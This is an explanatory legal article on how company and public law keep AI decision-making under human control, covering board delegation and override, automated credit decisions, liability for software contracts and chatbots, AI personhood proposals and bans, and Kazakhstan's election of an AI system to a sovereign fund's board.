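# Human Legal Control over AI Decision-Making in Organisations: Board Authority, Override and the Status of AI Recommendations

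## What does it mean to put an AI system under human legal control?

Human legal control over AI decision-making is the set of rules that give people the final say over decisions AI systems make or help to make, and hold those people responsible for the results. In companies, these rules come mainly from company law, which gives power to a board of directors and lets the board delegate some of it to managers and staff. In government, they come from public law. Most of the rules are much older than AI. Legislators and judges wrote them with committees, clerks and hired experts in mind, and companies now have to apply them to software that can refuse a loan in under a second.

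Legal control here means who has the authority to make a decision, whose decision it counts as in law, and who may stop or reverse it. Whether a system does what its makers intended is a separate, technical question.

### Persons, companies and boards

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and owe duties in its own name. Human beings, whom lawyers call "natural persons", are legal persons, and so are companies. Möslein's *Robots in the Boardroom* explains that a company can enter into contracts, own assets and sue, and that its creditors cannot reach its shareholders' private property. An AI system is not a legal person, so when it has "decided" something, lawyers still have to find a person whose decision it was.

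A company can act only through people. According to Möslein, companies all over the world delegate management to a board of directors, which the shareholders elect periodically and which has authority over all but the most fundamental decisions.

Authority inside a company runs from statute to the company constitution (its founding rules), then to the shareholders, the board, the officers, the employees, and finally the tools the employees use. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, section 141 of the *General Corporation Law* puts a corporation's business under the management or direction of its board, unless the statute or the corporation's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. It also requires every director to be a natural person. Officers such as the chief executive get their titles and duties from the bylaws or a board resolution.

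Shareholders own the company but do not run it, as the online law textbook Open Casebook explains. Their main power is over who sits on the board. In Delaware, holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director with or without cause. Some major transactions also need shareholders' consent, as *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its company law, notes.

The United Kingdom reaches a similar result by different means. *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008* set default founding rules, which apply to a limited company so far as it has not written its own. In the set for private companies limited by shares, article 3 makes the directors responsible for managing the business. Article 4 lets the shareholders order the directors to do or not do a particular thing by special resolution, which requires three quarters of the votes. The resolution does not invalidate anything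 the directors did before it passed. Article 5 lets the directors delegate their powers on whatever terms they think fit, and revoke any delegation, in whole or in part, or change its terms.

That power to revoke is the legal basis for override. Anyone who delegated authority can take it back, provided they have not given away so much that they can no longer judge for themselves, which lawyers call abdication. A tool at the end of the chain of delegation holds no authority of its own. When people say that a bank has "given a model authority" to lend, they mean that someone with authority has arranged for the model's output to take effect.

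### Two kinds of constitution

The word "constitution" can mean the founding rules of a company or the basic law of a state, and the two bind different people.

Part 3 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006* defines a company's constitution as its articles together with certain resolutions and agreements. These bind the company and its members (in most companies, the shareholders) as if each had promised to observe them. The shareholders can amend the articles by special resolution, unless the company has entrenched a provision to make it harder to change. According to the Act's official notes, the constitution is a special kind of contract that gives no rights to anyone outside it. Directors have a separate statutory duty to follow it.

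If a bank's articles require a human to approve any loan above £1 million before it is made, that rule binds the bank and its shareholders, and a director who ignored it would breach a duty to the company. A disappointed borrower, however, could not sue under the rule. It would not bind the firm that supplied the lending software either, so the bank would have to put the same requirement into its contract with that firm.

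A country's constitution, such as the US Constitution or Germany's Basic Law, binds public bodies like legislatures, ministries, courts and the police. It affects private companies mostly indirectly, through statutes that a legislature may or may not pass. The same scoring model can therefore be subject to different limits in a private bank than in a public housing office.

### Four degrees of AI authority, and one loan

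Möslein separates AI that supports directors from AI that replaces them. A finer scale is more useful for ordinary business decisions. A system can inform, recommend, decide unless a human objects, or decide finally. A system that only informs or recommends is advisory, because its output has no legal effect until a human adopts it. A system whose output takes effect without a human first adopting it makes binding automated decisions, even if someone had a chance to object.

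In a hypothetical case, a woman asks a bank for a loan of 20,000 euros. The bank's board has delegated consumer lending to a head of credit, who has authorised loan officers to approve loans of that size.

In the mildest arrangement, the system only provides information to a person who decides. For example, it gathers a loan applicant's income, debts and payment history and calculates a 9% chance that she will default. A loan officer reads the file and refuses the loan. Legally, the bank made that decision through the officer. The officer can change the decision the next morning, and the head of credit or the board can overrule the officer. An approval is harder to reverse because once the bank and the applicant have signed, the bank owes her the money, and overruling the officer does not cancel the contract.

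If the system also recommends a decision, the officer receives the same file with the word "refuse" at the top. Formally, little has changed, since she still decides and the same people can still reverse her. In practice, the recommendation may already have settled the matter, and European data protection law takes account of that. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, prohibits wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with certain exceptions. The leading case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and a woman known in the proceedings as OQ, whose bank had refused her a loan. *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, by the law firm TLT, recounts the agency's defence that it only produced a score and that the bank was responsible for the decision.

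The EU's Court of Justice rejected that defence in December 2023. The case note *OQ v Land Hessen* reproduces the passage in which the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court took that reliance from the German court's description of the facts, which included a finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The question of who decided can therefore have two correct answers, because the bank refused the loan for the purposes of contract, while the agency's score was the decision for the purposes of Article 22. The ruling depends on how lenders behave, so a bank whose officers often departed from the score would presumably have a better case that its people were deciding.

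In the third arrangement, the system's decision takes effect unless a human objects. For example, the system puts a refusal in a queue, and the letter goes out at five o'clock unless an officer has stopped it. No human adopts the decision, but it is still the bank's, because the bank's managers built the queue and chose to treat silence as agreement. The default outcome matters because a mistaken approval may bind the bank before anyone corrects it. The bank can correct a mistaken refusal with a phone call and an apology, though the applicant may have lost a flat in the meantime.

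Finally, the system can answer the applicant itself, within seconds and with no human step. The bank has again made the decision in law, and it can withdraw a refusal at any time by making an offer. TLT lists the grounds on which EU law permits a wholly automated decision: it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. Where the bank relies on contract or consent, the applicant can also insist that a human step in.

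An automated approval is harder for the board to override because it gives an outsider rights. Suppose the bank is a British company whose articles forbid consumer loans above £15,000, but the system, set up with the directors' authority, has just granted one of £20,000. Section 40 of the *Companies Act 2006* protects a borrower who deals with the bank in good faith by treating the directors' power to bind the company, or to authorise others to bind it, as free of any limit in the company's constitution. The borrower has no duty to check for such limits, and anyone who alleges bad faith has to prove it. The board can switch the system off at once, but it cannot use the cap in its articles to get out of the loan.

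### The right to override and the ability to do it

In contract law, the bank is the decision-maker throughout the example. But its staff have less opportunity to step in from one degree to the next, so the bank keeps the legal right to override decisions while it begins to lose the practical ability to do so.

An officer may have full authority to reject any recommendation but no realistic way to use it. If she has 200 files to clear in an eight-hour day, she has 144 seconds for each. Besides time, she needs to see what the score is based on, know enough to question it, and work for someone who will not penalise her for doing so. The SCHUFA case shows how small the human role can become. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that even if humans were involved, they were following the scores for almost all credit decisions. This alone does not prove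 that they were unable to disagree, since people would also follow a very good score nearly every time. A better test is whether they rejected the scores that were wrong.

Someone can also have the practical ability to stop an AI system without the legal authority to do so. An engineer with the right password, for example, can shut down a lending system at midnight. Shareholders have the authority if they can gather three quarters of the votes, but calling a meeting takes weeks, and the system may have granted thousands of loans by then.

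The accounting firm PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) tells directors to expect management to settle in advance when a human must approve, review or override a system's outputs, and whether those outputs are explainable and auditable enough for the context. This seems right, but the board has to understand management's answers. In the Chartered Governance Institute's *Our annual Boardroom Bellwether report* (2026), which draws on more than 300 governance professionals, only 6.5% of respondents rated their board's AI capability as strong.

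### How boards use AI in 2026

Directors are also using AI in their own work, though estimates of how many vary widely depending on who runs the survey. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) reports the lowest figure. OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) and Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, produced with the Diligent Institute, report much higher ones. OnBoard and Diligent both sell software to boards, as does Orgbrain, which partnered with the Norwegian School of Economics on *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026). Most respondents to Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), conducted with the Society for Corporate Governance, were company secretaries and in-house lawyers rather than directors.

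| Survey | Who answered | Use of AI in board work | Rules on that use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, September 2026 | About 600 directors of US public companies | 40%, up from 35% a year earlier | No figure |
| Corporate Board Member, June 2026 | 104 directors of US public companies | 82% in the past six months, up from 66% in September 2025 | 54% have no guidance; 6% have a formal policy specific to the board |
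| OnBoard, June 2026 | 531 governance professionals | 10% had not used AI, down from 31% in 2025 | 63% of boards have no formal policy |
| Lang and colleagues, April 2026 | 777 board members in Norway | 73%, including 16% who were only experimenting | 57% have no formal guidelines; 14% have clear ones |
| Deloitte, July 2026 | 92 public and 14 private companies | 71% of public-company respondents did not know | 51% of public companies have no board-specific policy or guidance |

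Differences in wording probably explain some of the spread. PwC's figure is for directors who use AI "in their oversight role", while Corporate Board Member counted any use of generative AI in board work over six months, which would include editing an email. Self-selection also matters. Lang and colleagues recruited through board associations and LinkedIn, and describe their adoption figures as an upper bound. These surveys don't support a more precise estimate of the true rate among directors than between two in five and nine in ten, and rising.

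The figures on rules vary less between surveys. In each survey that asked, more than half of respondents had no formal policy or guidance for the board. Where rules do exist, they mostly cover confidentiality and approved tools. Only 8% of the public companies in Deloitte's survey expect anyone to review AI output or check it for accuracy, the kind of rule most relevant to override. Most of the people responsible for board procedures could not tell whether directors were using AI at all.

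Directors' use of AI falls largely at the informing end of the scale. In Norway, the most common uses were drafting communications (43% of users), pre-reading and summarising board papers (40%) and taking notes (39%). Risk assessment and scenario planning were about half as common. Around 30% of the American directors surveyed by Corporate Board Member had used AI to summarise board papers. Lloyds Banking Group has gone a step further. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the bank became the first FTSE 100 company to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board, reportedly for planning agendas and for analysis before high-level meetings.

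Few directors want to go much further up the scale. Of the Norwegian respondents, 53% were comfortable with AI as decision support and 13% with AI as a decision-maker, and Lang and colleagues found that training made little difference to the 13% figure. In the United States, 35% of the directors in PwC's survey listed overreliance on AI and the resulting weakening of human judgment among their main worries. Birchall cites a survey by Board Intelligence, another seller of board software, of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, in which 49% of directors said their board was reviewing which decisions humans should keep making.

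## If an AI system is not a legal person, who is bound by what it does?

In the loan example, the bank owed the borrower the money even when its software had approved the loan, because the law treats software as a tool of whoever uses it. Lawyers call the rules that connect an act to a person "attribution". These rules are elaborate for human employees, who are persons themselves and may have acted without permission, but simpler for machines. Courts applied the simpler rules to ticket machines decades before anyone applied them to AI.

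### Why AI counts as a tool

Nobody can sue an AI system, because a defendant must be capable of owing duties. It also owns no money or property, so even a customer who won a judgment against it would have nothing to collect. Punishment would not work either, because the owner would pay any fine and a prison sentence would have no effect.

An AI system also cannot be an agent in the legal sense, even if it is sold as an "AI agent". In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, called the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal loyalty, and an agent who claims authority the principal never gave may have to compensate an outsider who believed the claim. A program cannot agree to such an arrangement or pay compensation. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, therefore classes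 computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

An AI system's lack of legal personality mostly helps outsiders who deal with the company. A company can sometimes escape a contract by showing that an employee had no authority to make it and that the other side should have realised this. That argument is much harder to make about software the company set up to deal with the public.

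### How software makes a contract

Suppose a retailer's purchasing program orders 500 chairs from a manufacturer's sales program overnight, while everyone at both companies is asleep. The manufacturer has put its program online ready to sell at listed prices, the retailer's program accepts one of those prices, and the two messages match. Each message counts as coming from the company that runs the program, because that company set the program up to send such messages. The two companies therefore have a contract.

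In the United States, the rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law from the Uniform Law Commission that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without an individual's review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or looked at the terms. An individual can also make a contract with an electronic agent, for example by clicking a button that they know will complete a purchase.

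Section 14 answers the objection that a contract needs a human who meant to make it. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The official comment says that a person's actions include those of an electronic agent the person uses, and describes the agent as that person's tool. The term "electronic agent" is therefore misleading, because the tool is not an agent in law.

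Section 10 of the Act also lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with a company's program undo the result if the program offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from it. This protects a shopper who typed 100 instead of 10, but it does not help a company whose own program made a bad transaction.

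### Quoine and the programmer's knowledge

The hard cases arise when people want to get out of what their software has agreed to. The leading example is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main "market-maker", constantly offering to buy and sell so that trading kept going. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but neglected to update its quoting program. As a result, the program could no longer fetch outside prices and stopped placing new orders for trades between ether and bitcoin.

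By 19 April few such orders were left. With so few prices available, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a preset price whenever it found too few orders in the market. Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director who had written nearly all the program, had set that price at 10 bitcoin per ether. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309.2518 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for 3,092.517116 bitcoin.

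Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Four of the five appeal judges held that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling the trades. They did not set damages, which the trial court had left for a later stage.

The court accepted that the contracts could be formed without anyone knowing they were being made. It relied on a 2007 English case about insurers whose software automatically issued policies to brokers. Those insurers had undertaken to honour policies they did not yet know about. The 2007 judgment drew on Lord Denning's 1971 analysis of a ticket machine, whose owner makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money.

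Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side knew it. A more flexible version of the rule applies if the other side only ought to have known and also behaved unconscionably. But a program doesn't know anything, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

The court looked to the programmer's state of mind because B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and the programmer had decided what it would do. The court considered the period from the programming until the contract, including what anyone running the program learned in that time. A firm that discovers a glitch and leaves its software on to profit from it therefore cannot rely on the programmer's earlier ignorance of the glitch.

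The judges then asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit that. They found that he was not. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. To expect such a mistake, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". The majority also doubted that there was a relevant mistake, because the customers had been wrong about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract.

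Lord Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Such a trader would have thought that the system had broken down, as Boonen did when he emailed Quoine the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Lord Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, as nobody suggested that this would harm B2C2 or a third party.

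His result seems fairer on these facts. But the majority replied that the parties could have bargained for a right to review or cancel trades, and they did not. Quoine's own terms described a filled order as irreversible. Quoine had warned in a separate risk statement that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this gave it no right to do so. A company that wants a human to be able to override its software's contracts has to write that power into its terms beforehand.

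Today's AI systems are often not deterministic, and no programmer chooses their individual answers. *Quoine* therefore leaves open whose mental state should count when such a system makes a contract with no human involved at the time, a question that *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop once a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own".

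Boonen was both the programmer and a director, so it was easy to treat his knowledge as B2C2's. A retailer that rents a language model has no such person, since the engineers who trained the model know nothing about the retailer's chairs. The sensible approach would be to ask what the retailer's own staff knew when they wrote the instructions, set the spending limits and left the system running. The majority's willingness to count the knowledge of whoever runs a program supports this approach, but it is a guess that courts will adopt it.

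### Moffatt and the airline's chatbot

Companies also use AI to give information, and liability for that information usually depends on fault. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot's answer was that he could claim the reduced fare after the trip, but it linked to a page that contradicted this, according to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall's *BC tribunal finds Air Canada liable for inaccurate advice*. The airline refused to pay. Moffatt claimed 880 Canadian dollars, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that in February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online, awarded him $650.88 in damages.

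The case became famous for the argument that a chatbot is a separate legal entity, which Air Canada may not quite have made. Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, reproduces the key paragraph, in which the tribunal records the airline as arguing, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal inferred from this that the chatbot was being treated as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that a chatbot is just part of the airline's website.

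Air Canada's argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person. Companies are generally liable for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work, so the airline could not have avoided Moffatt's claim by blaming a ticket clerk.

According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt relied on the statement and lost money. The negligence requirement limits the decision's scope, because a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might defeat a similar claim, although care is no defence if a company's software has made a binding contract. The decision also carries little authority. Hedley (2024), who opened the scholarly exchange to which Low was replying, called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial,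 though he expected many similar cases.

Legislators and regulators can make the user of an AI system responsible in plainer terms. India's securities regulator, SEBI, has done so in Regulation 16C. Bar and Bench's *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?* reports that firms under SEBI's supervision are "solely responsible" for the output of any AI tool they deploy, whether they built it or bought it. A broker whose software gives bad advice therefore remains answerable to the regulator even if a vendor supplied it. The broker could presumably still recover its losses from the vendor if their contract allows it, since the rule concerns what the firm owes to others. Bar and Bench proposes extending this approach to the boards of listed companies through India's listing rules.

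### Would it help to make AI a legal person?

Legislatures have made companies legal persons even though companies have no minds. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, argues that legislatures could do the same for AI once it acquires self-awareness, agency and general intelligence. An AI system could then manage a firm in its own right instead of being the firm's property.

Rhee thinks this is desirable only if AI creates more value as a manager than as a tool, and he argues from economic theory that it would. He would still allow AI managers only in private firms that are not corporations, where American law already allows a manager to be a legal person other than a human being. He would also require federal registration and reporting, a minimum amount of capital in return for limited liability, and rules for removing an AI manager.

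The claim that personhood would add value is the weaker part of the case for it. Companies already get most of what they want from a capable AI system while it is legally a tool, including binding contracts made at any hour. Personhood would add only the powers and duties of a separate entity, such as owning assets, bearing liability and holding office. These would have to outweigh the drawbacks of creating a new kind of legal person, and so far the claim that they would is a prediction about firms that do not exist. Self-awareness seems irrelevant to business law, since companies are legal persons without it.

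Critics worry that AI personhood would shield the people behind the system. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins, commenting on an Argentine bill for companies without humans, points out that directors face personal liability, disqualification and prison, and that an AI corporation would remove this deterrent. An article in Bar and Bench makes a similar point about India, where courts convict a company by finding a guilty mind among the people who direct it. An AI director would have no such mind, leaving what the article calls a vacuum. The article adds that the European Parliament's 2017 proposal for "electronic personhood" failed because it risked shielding the humans responsible.

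How much creditors would lose if an AI system became a legal person depends on its role. If it only managed a firm, they would lose little, because the firm would still have to honour the contracts its manager made, as it does with a human manager. If the AI system itself were the party to the contract, they could lose a lot. Suppose a system with €1 million of its own capital causes €5 million of losses. The victims can claim against everything its owner has if the system is a tool, but €4 million goes unpaid if it is a separate person with limited liability. Rhee's capital requirement narrows that gap only if the regulator guesses the right figure in advance.

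The critics have the better argument about punishment, because a legislature can require an AI system to hold money but cannot make it afraid of prison. Companies cannot fear prison either, which is why the law also holds the people who run them responsible. Bar and Bench notes that Indian courts have recognised Hindu deities, and briefly the rivers Ganga and Yamuna, as legal persons, but that each acts through an accountable human being. An AI manager would have no accountable human acting for it.

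Rhee's removal rules would let someone dismiss the AI manager, but that power alone would not make the person liable for what the system had already done. A legislature could add liability for failing to act on warnings. This would deal with much of the shielding problem, but it would also bring back the human responsibility that made a separate AI person seem useful.

### States that have ruled it out

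Four American states have enacted laws against AI personhood. Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022), AI "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho", and neither shall animals, "environmental elements" or inanimate objects. In 2023, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* excluded AI from the meaning of "person", and the exclusion is still in the North Dakota Century Code.

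Under the Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), courts, the legislature and other public bodies with power to make rules or decide cases "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI or any of ten other categories, including plants and the weather. The newest law is Tennessee's, which the law firm Orrick dates to 23 April 2026. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* summarises it as excluding AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the definition of "person" throughout the state's code.

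*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes the Idaho and Utah statutes as a backlash against efforts to win legal personhood for animals, nature and sentient machines; AI was not the main target at first. In *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Tammy Nichols, an Idaho legislator who backed that state's law, cites "individual accountability" among her reasons, at least in hindsight. By 2026 the argument also covered AI in business. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions AI-powered robots that companies had appointed as chief executives.

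Other states have only bills:

- **Oklahoma:** The House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). It then stalled in the Senate, as HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports. Its sponsor told a reporter that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, in a remark that Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes.
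- **Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington:** The Regulatory Review listed bills in all four as pending in June 2026. The last three copy Utah's list of categories.
- **Kentucky:** A legislator announced a bill in September 2026 to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it as a shield from criminal liability, as James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports.

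The enacted laws have had little immediate effect on liability, since AI systems were not legal persons in those states before. Utah defines personhood to include obligations as well as rights, so a Utah court could not accept that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions. Which human or company is liable still depends on the ordinary rules of attribution, or on a rule as direct as Regulation 16C.

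The Regulatory Review objects that the state laws have no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing the science of AI consciousness, and suggests that Oklahoma could have made its bill lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it. Such a clause would have little downside, because the worry that companies might blame their software applies whether or not the software is conscious. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has also challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers. The case was pending in June.

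None of the four enacted laws has a separate clause barring AI from serving as a director or officer. Ohio's bill comes closer, since it would deny AI systems legal rights in the role of manager, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. The definitions of "person" in North Dakota and Tennessee may have a similar effect in some firms. If a statute in either state lets any "person" manage a limited liability company, an AI system does not qualify, which blocks the route Rhee proposes. Company law is usually the main obstacle to an AI system holding a seat on a corporate board.

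## Can an AI system sit on a board and vote?

In most places an AI system cannot sit on a board and vote, because company statutes allow only human beings or, in the least strict cases, legal persons to be directors. A company can still use a system in board meetings, give it the board papers and request its recommendation on every item. In September 2025, the shareholder of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund elected an AI system to the fund's board, and the fund announced that the system would vote.

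### Who may be a director

Delaware's rule that directors must be natural persons has close equivalents elsewhere. Section 149(1) of India's Companies Act 2013 requires a board "consisting of individuals". Article 54(1) of Kazakhstan's law *On joint stock companies* (2003) allows only individuals to be board members. Section 69(7) of South Africa's Companies Act 2008 instead makes a "juristic person", meaning a company or other artificial legal person, ineligible.

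UK law is less strict. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, so companies can fill the other seats. Parliament passed a general ban on corporate directors in 2015, but ministers delayed bringing it into force for years.

| Place | Who may be a director | If a legislature made AI systems legal persons |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Natural persons only | Still excluded |
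| India | Individuals only | Still excluded |
| Kazakhstan | Individuals only | Still excluded |
| South Africa | No juristic persons | Probably still excluded, as a juristic person |
| United Kingdom | At least one natural person | Possibly eligible for the other seats |

These differences would matter for AI systems only if a legislature created AI persons, as Rhee suggests. Even then, AI systems could not sit on most boards until the legislature also changed the rule on directors.

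A British company could try to get around the rule by appointing a second company as a director and letting software choose how that company votes. But the second company needs a human director of its own, who would have to answer for letting the software decide.

The Kazakh statute illustrates what the rule protects. Directors must exercise independent judgment, and they are liable for losses they cause the company through bad faith or inaction. The minutes record how each director voted, and a director who voted against a harmful decision is generally not liable for it. A conviction for certain economic crimes bars a person from company office for five years. These provisions depend on the voter having money and a career and wanting to keep both.

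Rules for officers, such as the chief executive or the secretary, can be looser than rules for directors. Nevada requires a corporation's officers to be natural persons. California's Corporations Code lists the officers a corporation must have without requiring them to be human, and its general definition of "person" includes corporations. But software is not a corporation either, so if a Californian company named its software "chief executive", the office would probably be legally vacant.

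### Two systems that only observed

The best-known early case is VITAL, a program that analysed life-science companies for Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm. In 2014 the firm announced that it had appointed VITAL to its board with an equal vote on investments. Hong Kong law gave the program no such status, and in practice the firm treated it as an observer.

Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's managing partner, later said that the board had nevertheless agreed not to make an investment unless VITAL's analysis supported it. Such an agreement would give an observer something close to a veto, which a director with one vote among several does not have. However, the human directors could have dropped the agreement at any meeting, so legally they were following advice rather than being outvoted.

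The second case was more careful from the start. In 2024 International Holding Company, an investment group listed in Abu Dhabi, created the position of AI observer for Aiden Insight, a system built by the Abu Dhabi technology company G42. According to *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025), by the law firm Unicase, Aiden follows the discussion as it happens, picks out themes, and offers data and recommendations. Aiden has no vote, so the validity of a decision does not depend on whether it voted.

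### SKAI, the elected system

Samruk-Kazyna holds the Kazakh state's stakes in many of the country's largest companies, including oil and gas, mining, railway and energy companies. It has $96 billion in assets, according to *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026). The government is its only shareholder and elects its directors, and the prime minister chairs the board.

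On 25 September 2025 the government removed one director from Samruk-Kazyna's board, leaving six, as the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) reported in *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). The next day the government elected a seventh member, SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence). The fund's annual report for 2025 lists the election in the chapter *Board of Directors and its Committees*.

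The fund announced SKAI publicly on 2 October, when it presented the system to the country's president at a technology forum. Samruk-Kazyna called it a "digital independent member" of the board with voting rights in *First in the Region* (2025). Marabai (2025) reports in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine* that SKAI would vote on strategic and financial decisions. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model called Alem LLM, and the fund gave it internal and external regulations and every board decision since 2008. It runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's portfolio companies, so that the data stays in the country.

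Fergana News, which covers Central Asia, asked whether SKAI would help the fund or was just a publicity stunt. The first board meeting with SKAI did not settle that question. In the prime minister's office's account, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in nine months, to 721 billion tenge. The account does not mention a vote.

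A junior analyst could have read out the same figures, and some of the published ones needed checking. The account reports 7,227 contracts with 497 producers in 2025, against 414 contracts with 516 producers in the same months of 2024. It is hard to see how 516 producers could have shared 414 contracts. The 2024 number may only be a misprint in the press release, but querying such figures is part of a director's job.

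According to the annual report, SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held between its election and the end of the year. The report attributes board members' absences to "objective reasons".

Descriptions of SKAI's position have varied. The fund's October announcement called it an independent director, as did a formal notice to the stock exchange, according to Unicase. The annual report lists SKAI only as a member of the board, but lists four human directors as independent directors. The fund's sustainability report, in the chapter *Board of Directors*, records eight members at the end of 2025, "4 of whom are independent directors", and these are the same four humans. In 2026, a draft Hong Kong listing document for the state railway company, in its section *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, described SKAI as an additional member whom the shareholder had appointed "on a pilot basis".

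It made sense to stop calling SKAI independent. Kazakh law defines an independent director as someone who is not affiliated with the company or subordinate to its officers, and SKAI runs on a group company's computers. The "pilot" label is harder to fit into the law. The joint stock companies law provides for board members and for outside experts on board committees, but has no category for trial or additional members.

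### Did the government have the power to elect it?

The objection to SKAI's election is that only an individual may be a director, and SKAI is not an individual. The fund answered this in a letter to the Kazakhstan Association of Minority Shareholders, which Unicase summarises. It relied on a special statute that governs the fund, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2012). Article 8(1) provides that the board consists of a chairman and members elected by the sole shareholder. The sole shareholder elected SKAI, so on the fund's view SKAI is a member.

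A special statute can override general company law, but the fund's statute doesn't seem to override the requirement that directors be human. Under Article 2(3), ordinary company law applies to the fund unless the special statute provides otherwise, and Article 8(1) covers only who chooses the directors, not who can be chosen. Ordinary companies also have a rule about who elects their directors, and nobody thinks it removes the requirement.

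Unicase points out that if the fund is right that Article 8(1) replaced the eligibility rule, the government could presumably also elect a company to the board. Kazakhstan's domestic company law does not allow that, although the Astana International Financial Centre, a zone with its own legal rules, does.

The fund has also weakened its own argument by stating in its sustainability report that its criteria for choosing directors follow the joint stock companies law, which contains the natural-person rule. The government's approval does not solve the problem, because the government elected SKAI by an ordinary shareholder decision, which cannot amend a statute. Parliament could have added a one-sentence exception to the special statute.

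So the objection looks right, although Unicase is more cautious. Its article sets aside the legality of the appointment and asks whether someone could challenge the board's decisions. That question is more useful to anyone doing business with the fund, because the board approves large bond issues and purchases or sales of stakes of 10% or more in other companies.

### Who signs the ballot?

A board can vote without meeting. Each director fills in a ballot, the corporate secretary collects them, and the decision counts if enough arrive in time. Of Samruk-Kazyna's 21 board meetings in 2025, 16 were absentee votes, compared with four of ten in 2019.

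Unicase asks how SKAI is supposed to take part in absentee votes. SKAI cannot sign a ballot, and if an employee signs for it, that could amount to delegating a director's functions, which Article 54(1) prohibits. The employee is not a director and has no vote. The fund could avoid the ballot problem by leaving SKAI out of absentee votes, but a voting director would then miss about three quarters of the board's meetings.

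The fund seems to have included SKAI in absentee votes. SKAI took part in six meetings after its election, but the board met in person only five times in all of 2025, so at least one of the six must have been an absentee vote. Either somebody submitted a ballot on SKAI's behalf, or the fund recorded it as taking part without one.

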